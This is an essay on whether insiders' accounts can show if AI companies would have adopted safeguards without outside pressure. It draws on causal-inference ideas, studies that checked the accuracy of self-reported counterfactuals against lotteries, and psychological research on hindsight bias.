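# Asking insiders whether an AI safeguard would have been adopted without outside pressure

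## What insiders are asked, and why their answers are disputed

AI companies have adopted practices meant to reduce the harm their systems can do, such as testing models before release and adding parental controls to chatbots. They adopted many of these after governments, campaigners or journalists had demanded something similar. It is often unclear whether the companies would have acted without those demands. One way to find out is to interview or survey the people who were there. Evaluators of job-training programmes and political scientists who study lobbying ask their respondents the same kind of question.

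In a hypothetical case, an AI company starts giving an outside team access to each new model for testing before release. An engineer at the company says her team had planned this a year earlier. An official says the company agreed because his ministry asked. A campaigner says the company acted after a month of public criticism. All three could be honest and partly right, because the company might have made a plan, let it stall, and revived it after the ministry's request and the public criticism.

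The outside testing is a *safeguard*, a specific practice, policy or technical measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. *Outside pressure* is action by governments, campaigners, journalists, customers or investors that pushes an organization towards a safeguard. An *insider* is someone who saw the decision from within a company, government body or advocacy group involved in it, so the official and the campaigner may count as well as the engineer. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened without one stated thing, here the outside pressure. A *counterfactual report* is a respondent's statement about what would have happened in that case.

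Inside and outside influence are sometimes hard to separate. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most capable AI. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the government then puts pressure on Anthropic, Anthropic's staff will have helped create that outside pressure.

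### A real dispute

In 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide that spring sued OpenAI, alleging that the teenager had relied on ChatGPT as a coach. On 2 September the company announced parental controls for the coming month. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) said the wider work had "already been underway" and that the family features were started "earlier this year". The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the announcement "nothing more than OpenAI's crisis management team trying to change the subject" (Euronews, 2025).

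In late August, 44 state attorneys general had also warned OpenAI and other firms about children's safety, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware followed with a joint letter to OpenAI, as WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* recounts. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to an incentive beyond user safety, since his office and Delaware's were reviewing OpenAI's plan to convert into a more traditional for-profit company. OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September, amid what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) calls "mounting pressure".

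These statements conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI said that work began "earlier this year," which could mean before or after the death. Even if that is true, without any lawsuit OpenAI could have launched the controls on the same day, launched a weaker version a year later, or launched nothing. Edelson made a claim about motive, and Bonta made one about incentives. None of them said what OpenAI would have released, and by when, if the lawsuit and the letters had never come.

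### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians write Y(1) for what the organization did under the pressure and Y(0) for what it would have done without it. In the simplest version, Y equals 1 if the organization has the safeguard by a stated date and 0 if it does not, and the effect of the pressure is Y(1) − Y(0). Once the organization has adopted the safeguard by that date, Y(1) is known to be 1, and the dispute is over Y(0), which no one can observe. The effect is 0 if the organization would have had the safeguard by that date anyway, and 1 if it would not have.

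The engineer in the invented example claims that Y(0) = 1. The official and the campaigner both claim that Y(0) = 0, but the official is imagining a world without the ministry's request, and the campaigner is imagining one without the criticism. Both can be right if the company needed both forms of pressure. The statistician Paul Holland stressed, in laying out this way of thinking about causes, that an effect is always relative to some stated alternative.

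Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the obstacle its usual name, the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit (here, a company facing a particular decision), so nobody can observe the effect. Holland described two ways around the problem, but both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test, and both work badly here.

The statistical approach estimates a cause's average effect across many units instead of its effect in a single case. The estimate is the difference between the average outcomes of units exposed to the cause and units that were not. This requires a reasonable number of comparable units, some of them unexposed. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let a US government centre test their models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject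 to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that every major US frontier lab was then taking part. That leaves only five companies to study and no major US lab outside the scheme to compare them with. The same article presents the testing as something the industry had resisted for years and the government had now "secured", which comes close to asserting that the labs would not have agreed to it without outside pressure (Y(0) = 0).

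The approach Holland called scientific assumes instead that the unit stays the same over time. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the room light up credits the switch. Holland added that this inference would be much weaker if the light had already been going on and off for no apparent reason. AI companies are closer to that second case, because their models, rivals and risks change from month to month, and some safeguards may well be adopted without outside pressure.

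Insiders, like everyone else, have not observed Y(0), the outcome without outside pressure. An engineer who attended every meeting saw Y(1), the outcome with that pressure, and how it came about. Her account of what would have happened otherwise is a guess, though possibly a very well-informed one.

### Why researchers ask anyway

The small number of companies is one reason to rely on testimony. Another is that pressures tend to arrive together. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's chair, all endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, listed the pressures on them at the time: unpopular data centres, public alarm about catastrophe, midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress begging to stay in session and act, and a senator campaigning to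 make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. That is a reasonable guess at motive, but the timing alone cannot confirm it, because the possible causes all occurred at about the same time. Someone who attended the meetings could at least say which of these pressures were discussed.

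Much of the relevant deliberation is also private. Bloomberg Businessweek described a Slack message that reached Amodei days before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Senior safety staff worried that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone create bioweapons. If that exchange had stayed private, an outsider would have had to rely on that week's news to explain any safeguard that followed. Insiders may also know of earlier drafts, rejected budgets and lost arguments that outsiders don't.

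Political scientists who study lobbying have faced this problem for longer. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, observed that interviews can reveal developments that documents and surveys miss. A researcher who finds no lobbying in the visible record may conclude that there was no influence, when the lobbying took place in private. Influence can also occur without any lobbying. Dür's example is European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate how the farm lobbies will react and shape their proposals accordingly. Similarly, an AI company that adopts a safeguard to forestall a law could leave no letter or request on record, so the only evidence would be a few people's memories of being worried.

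Dür was not enthusiastic about interviews, though, because respondents misremember and some have reasons to shade the truth. Dür quotes two earlier reviewers of the field, Loomis and Cigler, who noted that lobby groups say they made a difference, while decision makers insist just as strongly that nobody outside swayed them. The campaigner and the engineer in the invented example fit that description fairly well.

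Cost is another reason to ask insiders. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) studies surveys that ask people in social programmes whether the programme helped them. It distinguishes this from asking whether they were satisfied, which requires them to judge the programme's quality but not to compare it with what would have happened if they had not taken part. The harder question is attractive because thousands of programmes will never be able to afford a good evaluation, and many already survey their participants. The paper tests the accuracy of such answers against randomized experiments, but a handful of AI companies cannot provide that check.

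### Process facts, stated reasons and counterfactual judgments

An interview about a safeguard usually yields a mixture of three kinds of material, and respondents slide between them without noticing.

- *Process facts* are what happened inside the organization: who proposed the safeguard, when work began, how many staff it had, what changed between drafts.
- *Stated reasons* are the arguments people gave at the time, for and against.
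- *Counterfactual judgments* are claims about Y(0).

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 shows how easily process facts and stated reasons can be mixed. Amodei said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported process facts from Amodei: dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following from the teams that build the models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted a stated reason, his wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), he also stressed that the decision was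 proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern of one, had prompted it.

Amodei ruled out a security incident as the trigger, but not outside pressure, so "proactive" is not a claim that Y(0) = 1. Anthropic was under plenty of outside pressure. It had listed its shares on 19 November, and on that day, Nolan reported, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The statements quoted here don't establish whether the company would have delayed training without this pressure. Writing about Anthropic in general, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, and that at other times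 circumstances force its hand in ways that are not obvious.

Researchers can check process facts, at least in principle, because they leave dated records, such as drafts, project plans and records of staff transfers. Outsiders can occasionally compel a company to hand these over. Miller's *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (2026) reports that in June 2026 state attorneys general demanded internal documents from OpenAI on matters including the safety of minors. OpenAI responded that it already had protective measures in place, according to AP's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Internal documents of that kind could show when engineers started work on the parental controls and what launch date they planned before the lawsuit.

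Stated reasons also appear in meeting minutes and messages. These records can show that a manager gave a certain reason on a certain day, but not that the reason influenced anyone.

There is usually no record to consult on whether a company would have adopted a safeguard without outside pressure. A dated launch plan makes it more likely that it would have, but companies sometimes delay or cancel such plans.

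Occasionally a company runs something like the comparison itself. In January 2026 xAI changed its chatbot Grok so that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, claimed a victory for the government and its Online Safety Act, ThePrint reported. The campaigner Andrea Simon said, in remarks carried by The Morning, that the change showed what victims, campaigners and "a show of strength from governments" could achieve. A statement from the company's side, which Taylor Wessing (2026) reproduced, blamed unexpected results on hacked prompts and added that "we fix the bug immediately". These accounts conflict in the usual way. But X also said that it was blocking users from *generating* such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". By its own account, then, the same company in the same week applied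 the block only where such images were illegal. Places without a ban therefore give a fair approximation to Y(0) for this part of the change, if Y(0) means the outcome without the legal ban. They don't show what X would have done about the rest if nobody had complained.

Insiders also make causal claims about organizations they do not belong to. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is well placed to know what Anthropic asked its recruits to say, but not why a rival then took up a practice, since Amodei was not an insider in the rival's meetings. Mowshowitz raised a different worry, that candidates may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic and so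 give rivals a false idea of its importance to recruiting. Even if they do, the rivals would still be under real pressure.

### Who relies on the answers

Legislators have the most immediate use for insiders' answers. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed a White House document of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That question underlies the White House's decision, and it also applies to frontier safety policies, in which AI companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

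A legislator who believes that companies would have adopted a safeguard without outside pressure has a reason to leave them alone. If that belief is wrong, the safeguard may last only as long as the outside attention does. A legislator can also make the opposite mistake and credit pressure for something the companies would have done anyway, which leads to rules that add paperwork and little safety. The first mistake seems worse to me when the harm is severe, but the second takes up scarce legislative time and can lock in a practice that engineers would have improved.

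A legislator also needs to know whether a company would keep a safeguard after adopting it, because a company can drop a safeguard it adopted voluntarily.

Funders of advocacy face a similar choice. They might give a campaign credit it did not earn and pay for more campaigns that change nothing, or believe a company's false assurance that it had planned the safeguard all along and close down the campaign that worked. Historians of the field, unlike funders and legislators, can wait for archives to open, but insiders' memories will be older by then. A mistaken history also does damage, because people will cite it as a precedent for trusting or dismissing companies' restraint the next time the question comes up.

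Some observers would rather judge companies by their actions than by interviews. After the chief executives' statements of 12 September, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. In a post that Berkowitz quoted, Sacks wrote that failing to do so would show they had only been seeking "regulatory capture" (rules bent to suit the companies they govern) or playing election-season politics. Anthropic's training delay eleven weeks later might count as passing that test, but it would not reveal Y(0), because the protests, the bills in Congress and the dare itself were all part of the pressure.

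## How accurate such answers have been when they could be checked

Nobody can check an insider's account of what one company would have done without outside pressure, because nobody can observe that outcome. But researchers can check similar accounts on average, across many people, when a programme has allocated its places by lottery. The average outcome for people who lost the lottery shows what would have happened, on average, to the winners without the programme, and researchers can compare this with what the winners believe would have happened.

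Few studies have checked how accurate such answers are. Smith and colleagues, whose 2021 book is the fullest treatment, had searched for over a decade and knew of only three other studies, two of them inspired by their own talks. The main tests concern people's jobs and small businesses, so they bear only indirectly on an AI company's decisions.

### Job training in the United States

The most detailed check uses the Job Training Partnership Act programme, the main US training scheme for disadvantaged people from 1982 to 1998. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006) draws on an official experiment that randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving two in three access to the programme. About 18 months later, interviewers asked those given access whether they had taken part and, if so, whether the training or other help had got them a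 job or made them better at one.

An experiment of this kind measures an average effect, but each respondent was talking about her own case. To test whether the answers varied with the true effects, Smith and colleagues needed estimates that differed from person to person, which they produced in two ways.

One way uses subgroups. The researchers fitted the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁D + b₂X + b₃DX + error,

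where Y is an outcome such as earnings, D is 1 for people given access and 0 for the rest, and X stands for characteristics recorded before the lottery, such as age or work history. The estimated effect for a person with characteristics X is b₁ + b₃X. If training raised earnings more for people who had worked recently, for example, everyone who had worked recently would get the higher estimate.

The other way uses ranks, assuming that someone at the 75th percentile of earnings among people with access would also have been at the 75th percentile without it. The programme's effect on that person is then the difference between the two groups' earnings at that percentile. The assumption is strong but not absurd for a programme whose effects were small compared with people's earnings.

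By either method, the answers had little relation to the estimated effects. Young men had the worst results on all eight measures of earnings and employment, yet they were the second most likely of four groups to say that the programme had helped. Young women were the most likely to say so, and their results were usually the second worst. Four groups are too few to establish a correlation, so the researchers also split the sample by race, schooling, marital status, site and other characteristics. They found roughly as many significant correlations as chance would produce. The one real exception came from the rank method, under which the share saying yes rose with the estimated effect among adult women, though it fell among young men.

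The answers were also too positive overall. On the rank assumption, the programme improved the employment of at most a few percent of respondents, yet well over half of every group said it had helped. Part of that gap could be explained by people who truthfully said yes because training had made them better at a job they would have had anyway. But that explanation hardly fits the people with no earnings in the 18 months after the lottery, more than half of whom also said yes. They may have been thinking of jobs they still hoped to get.

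A null result like this could arise even if respondents knew the truth, because the estimated effects were imprecise and that noise can hide a relationship. If the programme had helped everyone equally, there would also have been no variation in its effect for the answers to reflect. Smith and colleagues had some evidence against that possibility, since an earlier analysis by Heckman, Smith and Clements found that the standard deviation of the effect among adult women was at least about $675.

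Another problem is that yes-or-no answers show only how many people were helped, while an average effect also depends on how much each person gained. If 10 percent of one group gain $1,000 each and 20 percent of another gain $400 each, the first group has the higher average gain ($100 against $80), but twice the share of people in the second could truthfully say yes. Smith and colleagues had to assume that their data did not follow this pattern.

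These doubts matter less because the result does not stand alone. In their 2021 book, Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise for two other programmes: National Supported Work, which gave temporary subsidized jobs to people with poor work records, and Jobs First, a welfare reform in Connecticut. They found essentially no relationship in National Supported Work and a modest positive one in Jobs First, mostly among older participants. They conjectured that Jobs First did better because its survey worded the question differently. That is plausible, but the programmes also differed in their services and clients, and only an experiment that varies the wording alone can separate these explanations. They advised researchers to discount heavily any analysis built on the existing questions, and to try new ones.

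### Respondents as lay scientists

But the training participants' answers were not random. Smith and colleagues drew on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who described people explaining events in their own lives as "lay scientists". Like real scientists, they reason from data or theory, but their data are patchier, their theories are less well tested, and they have no colleagues to catch their mistakes.

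A *lay empiricist* judges a programme by what happened, most obviously by comparing life before it with life after it. The respondents seem to have done something like this. In Smith and colleagues' analysis, people whose earnings had risen most since before the lottery were generally more likely to credit the programme. Adults with higher earnings afterwards were also more likely to credit it, whatever they had earned before.

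A before-and-after comparison misleads if something else changed in the meantime, as nearly always happens in job training. People tend to apply when their earnings have just fallen, a pattern labour economists call Ashenfelter's dip. Many of those people's earnings would have recovered anyway, so a simple comparison makes the programme look more effective than it was.

A *lay theorist* pays little attention to the outcome and bases her answer on a general belief about what works, such as that more help does more good. The data fit this too. People who received classroom training in job skills, the most expensive service, were much more likely to say that the programme had helped. Subsidized on-the-job training, also costly, had a similar effect on the answers. Help with looking for a job was cheap and affected the answers less.

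Smith and colleagues took seriously a more charitable reading, which they called subjective rationality. It holds that respondents judged the programme correctly by their own standards, which covered more than earnings over 18 months. Respondents may have liked the classes or valued a friendly office. The chance of a favourable answer did vary between sites, by about 35 percentage points among adult men with other recorded characteristics held equal.

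The lay-theorist account predicts that favourable answers will rise with the cost of the service. The charitable reading gives no particular reason to expect this, though it is hard to rule out. For anyone who wants to know what a programme caused, the choice between the two matters less than it might seem, because under both the respondent has answered a different question from the researcher's.

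The evidence on outcomes is less clear. People who were earning well afterwards may have credited the programme because they used their earnings as a crude measure of its effect, or because it had helped them more. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate these explanations with their data.

Both habits can appear in interviews about safeguards. A campaigner who remembers that a company had no outside testing in March, faced criticism in April and announced testing in June is making a before-and-after comparison. Something like Ashenfelter's dip may affect that comparison, because criticism often follows an incident, and the incident alone might have led the company to start testing. An official who reasons that a year of meetings with ministers must have achieved something is relying on the theory that more effort has more effect.

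### Business owners in Nigeria

David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, asked for numbers rather than the yes or no that the training survey asked for, and the people he asked had far more at stake. In 2011 the Nigerian government launched a business plan competition that drew almost 24,000 applications. The best plans won automatically, and organizers then drew another 729 winners at random from 1,841 semifinalists (McKenzie 2017, *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*). Each winner received about $50,000, in instalments.

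The grants worked. Three years after applying, winners who had proposed a new business were 37 percentage points more likely than the losers to be running one. Among applicants who already had a business, winning raised the chance that it survived by 20 points. It also made firms larger:

| Applicants | Losers with ten or more workers | Increase from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a new firm | 11% | 23 points |
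| Expanding an existing firm | 17% | 21 points |

At about the three-year mark, McKenzie asked the lottery's winners and losers how they would be doing if it had gone the other way for them. Each estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have and what their monthly sales would be (McKenzie 2016, *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*).

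Both groups overestimated the grant's effect. Winners believed that without it they would be doing worse than the losers actually were, and losers believed that with it they would be doing much better than the winners actually were. The losers were about right about how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but McKenzie cautioned that this may not reflect good judgment, because the true effect was close to the largest possible and left little room to overstate it. When the losers estimated how large their firms would have been if they had won, where they had more room to overstate, their answers were far too high.

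These respondents knew their own businesses in detail and were right that the money had a large effect, but they got its size wrong. Their answers also failed to correctly rank which kinds of applicant had gained most. The Nigerian results give no reason to expect that insiders all exaggerate to the same degree, so their answers may not show which safeguards depended most on outside pressure.

In Development Impact's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?*, McKenzie concluded that beliefs like these could not replace a control group, at least where businesses are changing quickly. That condition applies to AI companies, which change faster than most businesses.

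### Young women in Nairobi

A Kenyan study produced the most encouraging result and one of the worst. In *A Firm of One's Own* (2023), Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues followed 905 women from three poor neighbourhoods of Nairobi, aged 17 to 20 at the start. A lottery offered 40 percent of them a "microfranchise", a package of training, equipment and mentoring for opening a small salon or running a food cart. Another 20 percent were offered a $239 cash grant, and the other 40 percent got nothing. In the second year, the franchise offer had raised the share of women who were self-employed by 11.2 percentage points, and the grant offer had raised it by 12.3.

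The researchers asked women in the first two groups to picture 100 women like themselves from the same neighbourhood who had applied to the programme and been turned away, and to estimate how many were now running a business. They then asked the same question about 100 similar women who had been admitted. The difference between the two answers is the respondent's estimate of the programme's effect. The average estimate was 12.3 points in the franchise group and 10.6 in the grant group, both within two points of the measured effect.

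The same women also estimated how likely they would have been to be self-employed without the programme. This estimate is much closer to what interviewers ask a company insider for, and the answers were far less accurate.

| | Franchise group | Grant group |
|---|---|---|
| Actually self-employed in year 2 | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| Share of women like them, without the programme, whom they thought self-employed | 25.9% | 27.2% |
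| Own chance of self-employment without the programme, in their estimate | 39.9% | 30.9% |
| Women in the control group actually self-employed | 24.3% | 24.3% |

The franchise group's answers about themselves, taken at face value, imply that the programme made them 3.8 points less likely to be self-employed. The grant group's answers imply a gain of 6.2 points, about half the true figure.

Brudevold-Newman and colleagues set out the arithmetic behind this. Call the true effect β, the true rate of self-employment without the programme γ, and the rate respondents believe in γ̃. Let α be the extra amount that respondents add, on average, when they turn from women like themselves to themselves. Subtracting people's own counterfactual reports from the actual rate in their group gives

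β + (γ − γ̃) − α.

The difference between the franchise group's actual rate and the control group's was 11.8 points. The women overestimated the rate among other women by 1.6 points, but α, which measures how far they treated themselves as exceptions, was 14.0 points and accounted for nearly all of the error. Subtracting both from 11.8 gives −3.8. In the grant group, α was only 3.7 points.

The hundred-women method avoids α because it never asks respondents about themselves. It also cancels out errors common to both answers. The franchise group underestimated how many women had paid jobs both with and without the programme, but its estimate of the effect on paid work was only two points off.

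The women's success is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The measured effects on self-employment have standard errors of about four points, so agreement to within two points is partly luck. The measured effects on paid work were too small to distinguish from zero, so a match there is weak evidence of insight.

The Nairobi researchers tested whether beliefs were right on average, whereas Smith and colleagues tested whether the people who claimed more benefit had received more. The Nairobi data could hardly have supported the second test, because the researchers found no significant differences in the effect from one woman to another. A group's answers can be right on average even if no individual answer is very reliable.

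Still, the contrast within the study is hard to dismiss. The same women, judging the same outcome in the same year, were accurate about other women but inaccurate about themselves, even though they had the same knowledge of the neighbourhood when they answered both questions.

### Errors in both directions

The franchise group overstated what would have happened without help, and so understated the programme's effect. The Nigerian winners did the reverse, and the American trainees also seem to have overstated their programme's effect.

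Brudevold-Newman and colleagues attributed the Nairobi pattern to *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once they know it. A woman who now runs a salon finds it hard to remember when that seemed unlikely. The researchers added that people like to credit themselves for their successes. They also suggested that months of training and mentoring had changed how the women saw themselves, which would explain why α was so much larger for the franchise than for the cash. Six years later, women from the franchise group were also seven percentage points more likely than the control group to say that a woman helped into business would be better off after a month than one helped into a job.

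They offered hindsight bias as an explanation of McKenzie's findings too, but it would have produced the opposite error. Hindsight bias should have led the Nigerian winners to think that they would have succeeded without the grant, and so to understate its effect, but they exaggerated it. A lay theory that money makes firms grow fits better, because someone who believed it would expect $50,000, an enormous sum for a small firm, to have a large effect. The losers, who had no success of their own to explain, made the same mistake.

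If that is right, the direction of the error depends on what respondents find most striking. Large, sudden and visible help may get too much credit, while help that slowly changes people's skills and self-image may get too little. This is a guess from a handful of studies, and the Nairobi cash grant, which was visible, does not fit it neatly. But the studies do rule out a standard correction, such as subtracting ten points from every insider's estimate, because some insiders are likely to be wrong in the other direction.

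What happened at the Nairobi franchise could also happen at an AI company. Suppose outside pressure leads a company to start testing its models for dangerous capabilities. It hires a team to do the testing, and over two years it comes to regard testing as part of its character. Staff may then sincerely say that the company would have done it anyway, because they no longer notice how the pressure changed them.

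### What carries over to a company's decision

None of these respondents judged an organization's decision. A woman in Nairobi who says whether she would have opened a salon has to predict only her own behaviour, whereas an engineer who says whether her company would have accepted outside testing has to predict the behaviour of a group of executives, and she has heard some of their reasons second-hand and others not at all. Interviewing the executives instead only partly solves this problem. Smith and colleagues, following Nisbett and the psychologist Timothy Wilson, stressed that the ability to make good decisions is separate from the ability to say what caused them, so a chief executive could handle outside pressure expertly and still give a poor account of what it changed.

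Outside pressure is also harder to define than a grant, which arrives on a known date and goes to known recipients. Two insiders asked to imagine a company without that pressure may leave out different parts of it, as the official and the campaigner did in the invented example. Evaluators of energy subsidies face a more similar problem, since they ask firms whether they would have bought the same equipment without the money, but a subsidy is a definite sum.

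AI insiders also have no control group to draw on, because no one can picture a hundred companies like OpenAI that nobody has sued or lobbied. In Nairobi, the hundred women whom respondents pictured stood in for real people in neighbourhoods the respondents knew, and whether someone runs a business is fairly easy to see. So the question that worked there was about how other people were actually getting on, and hardly about a counterfactual.

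Something similar may be possible inside a company. An interviewer could ask the engineer how many of the last ten safety projects that reached the same stage of planning without outside demand were launched within a year. Her answer would be about things that happened, so project records could confirm or correct it. If three of the ten were launched, she would need a special reason to believe that this one would certainly have been launched without pressure. The comparison is weaker than a lottery, though, because campaigners don't choose their targets at random. They may concentrate on the safeguards that companies are most reluctant to adopt, in which case the launch rate among projects that attracted no attention would overstate the probability that Y(0) = 1.

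Averaging over more interviews removes only the errors that differ from one person to the next. The Nairobi researchers could average over hundreds of women, while a study of one company's decision might have eight interviews. But the franchise group's 14-point error was already an average, and interviewing another thousand women like them would barely have changed it. Colleagues who have told each other the same story of a decision for years are likely to share an error in the same way.

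The people surveyed also had less reason to slant their answers than most people interviewed about AI safeguards. A trainee had little to gain from saying that a course had helped her, and a losing applicant in Nigeria had nothing obvious to gain from exaggerating the benefit of a prize that had gone to someone else, yet they were still wrong. Engineers, officials and campaigners can make the same ordinary mistakes, and they also have reputations and budgets that depend on the answer.

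In other respects the company case is easier. Earnings rise and fall for many reasons, and a training course may change them too little for a woman to notice. A safeguard is usually either in place by a certain date or not, and pressure may have decided the outcome or had no effect on it. Insiders at AI companies can also handle probabilities, whereas about one in four of the Nairobi women could not say whether a 75 percent chance of rain or a 25 percent chance of sun was more likely. The researchers had to offer a version of the question with verbal answers, ranging from "definitely" to "definitely not".

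Insiders' greatest advantage over the people in these experiments is that they can observe an organization's deliberations. A company's intention to adopt a safeguard tends to involve a budget, a team and a launch date, and an insider may have known all three before the pressure began. A young woman's intention to open a salon may exist only in her head, and by the second year she may misremember it. An insider who knew the company's plans has evidence about Y(0) that the trainees, the business owners and the women in Nairobi mostly lacked. None of these experiments tested whether people with such evidence use it when they answer or fall back on before-and-after comparisons like everyone else.

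## Why answers go wrong, and in which direction

An insider who saw the launch plan, the budget and the arguments can still be wrong about what would have happened without outside pressure. Psychologists have described several errors that could mislead her. Some push answers towards "the company would have done it anyway" (Y(0) = 1), some towards "it acted because of the pressure" (Y(0) = 0), and some in either direction, depending on who is speaking. Most experiments on these errors used students or other volunteers with nothing at stake, so they show the direction of an error better than its likely size in an interview about AI.

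### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, though it was usually false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

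Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than students who did not know the ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some of that increase could be reasonable. A company's decision to adopt outside testing is some evidence that it was leaning that way, and Fischhoff acknowledged that people may learn something real from outcomes. But he also told another group the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, so they had largely failed to disregard what they knew.

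This error usually makes it look as if a safeguard was already likely to be adopted before any outside pressure. Suppose an engineer thought in January, before any such pressure, that her company had a 40 percent chance of starting outside testing by December. Fischhoff's students gave an outcome roughly double the odds when they knew it had happened. If the company did start testing, and knowing this had the same effect on her, she would later put the January chance at about 57 percent, making the testing seem to have been more likely than not.

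Hindsight can bias answers in either direction, because it makes an outcome seem to follow from whatever came before it, including outside pressure. Fischhoff's students also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats. A campaigner who remembers a petition, a hearing and a front-page story may find the company's decision as inevitable as the engineer does, but see it as the result of the campaign. The bias towards Y(0) = 1 should therefore be strongest among people who mostly saw events inside the company.

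Asking insiders what they expected at the time does not avoid the problem. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

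Later research suggests that the bias is real but modest. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they called small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. A difference of 0.39 would put the average person who knows the outcome at about the 65th percentile of those who don't.

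FORRT's online catalogue of replications, on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures. Hindsight bias can also affect some judgments and not others. In an experiment reported in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people found outcomes *less* inevitable once they knew them, yet still remembered their own expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. An insider might say that a decision could have gone either way and still misremember how confident she had been.

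Retelling a story may strengthen hindsight bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely an outcome had been, once using their knowledge of it and once trying to ignore that knowledge. Two weeks later, they all judged it again while trying to ignore the outcome. Those who had used their knowledge in the last judgment of the first session now gave the outcome a 63 percent chance on average, compared with 54 percent for the others. An executive who has spent two years explaining a safeguard to journalists has repeatedly told the story knowing that the safeguard was adopted.

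Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the main cause was probably how people think rather than what they want to be true. If so, promising anonymity would do little about it, because the respondent is not trying to protect anything.

### Poor access to one's own reasons

A manager can remember a decision accurately and still not know which considerations influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe how they reach a judgment, and that when asked why, they name a cause that seems plausible.

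Their evidence included a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to find several ways of tying together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

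Maier then asked where the idea had come from. People gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said it had helped them and the real hint had not.

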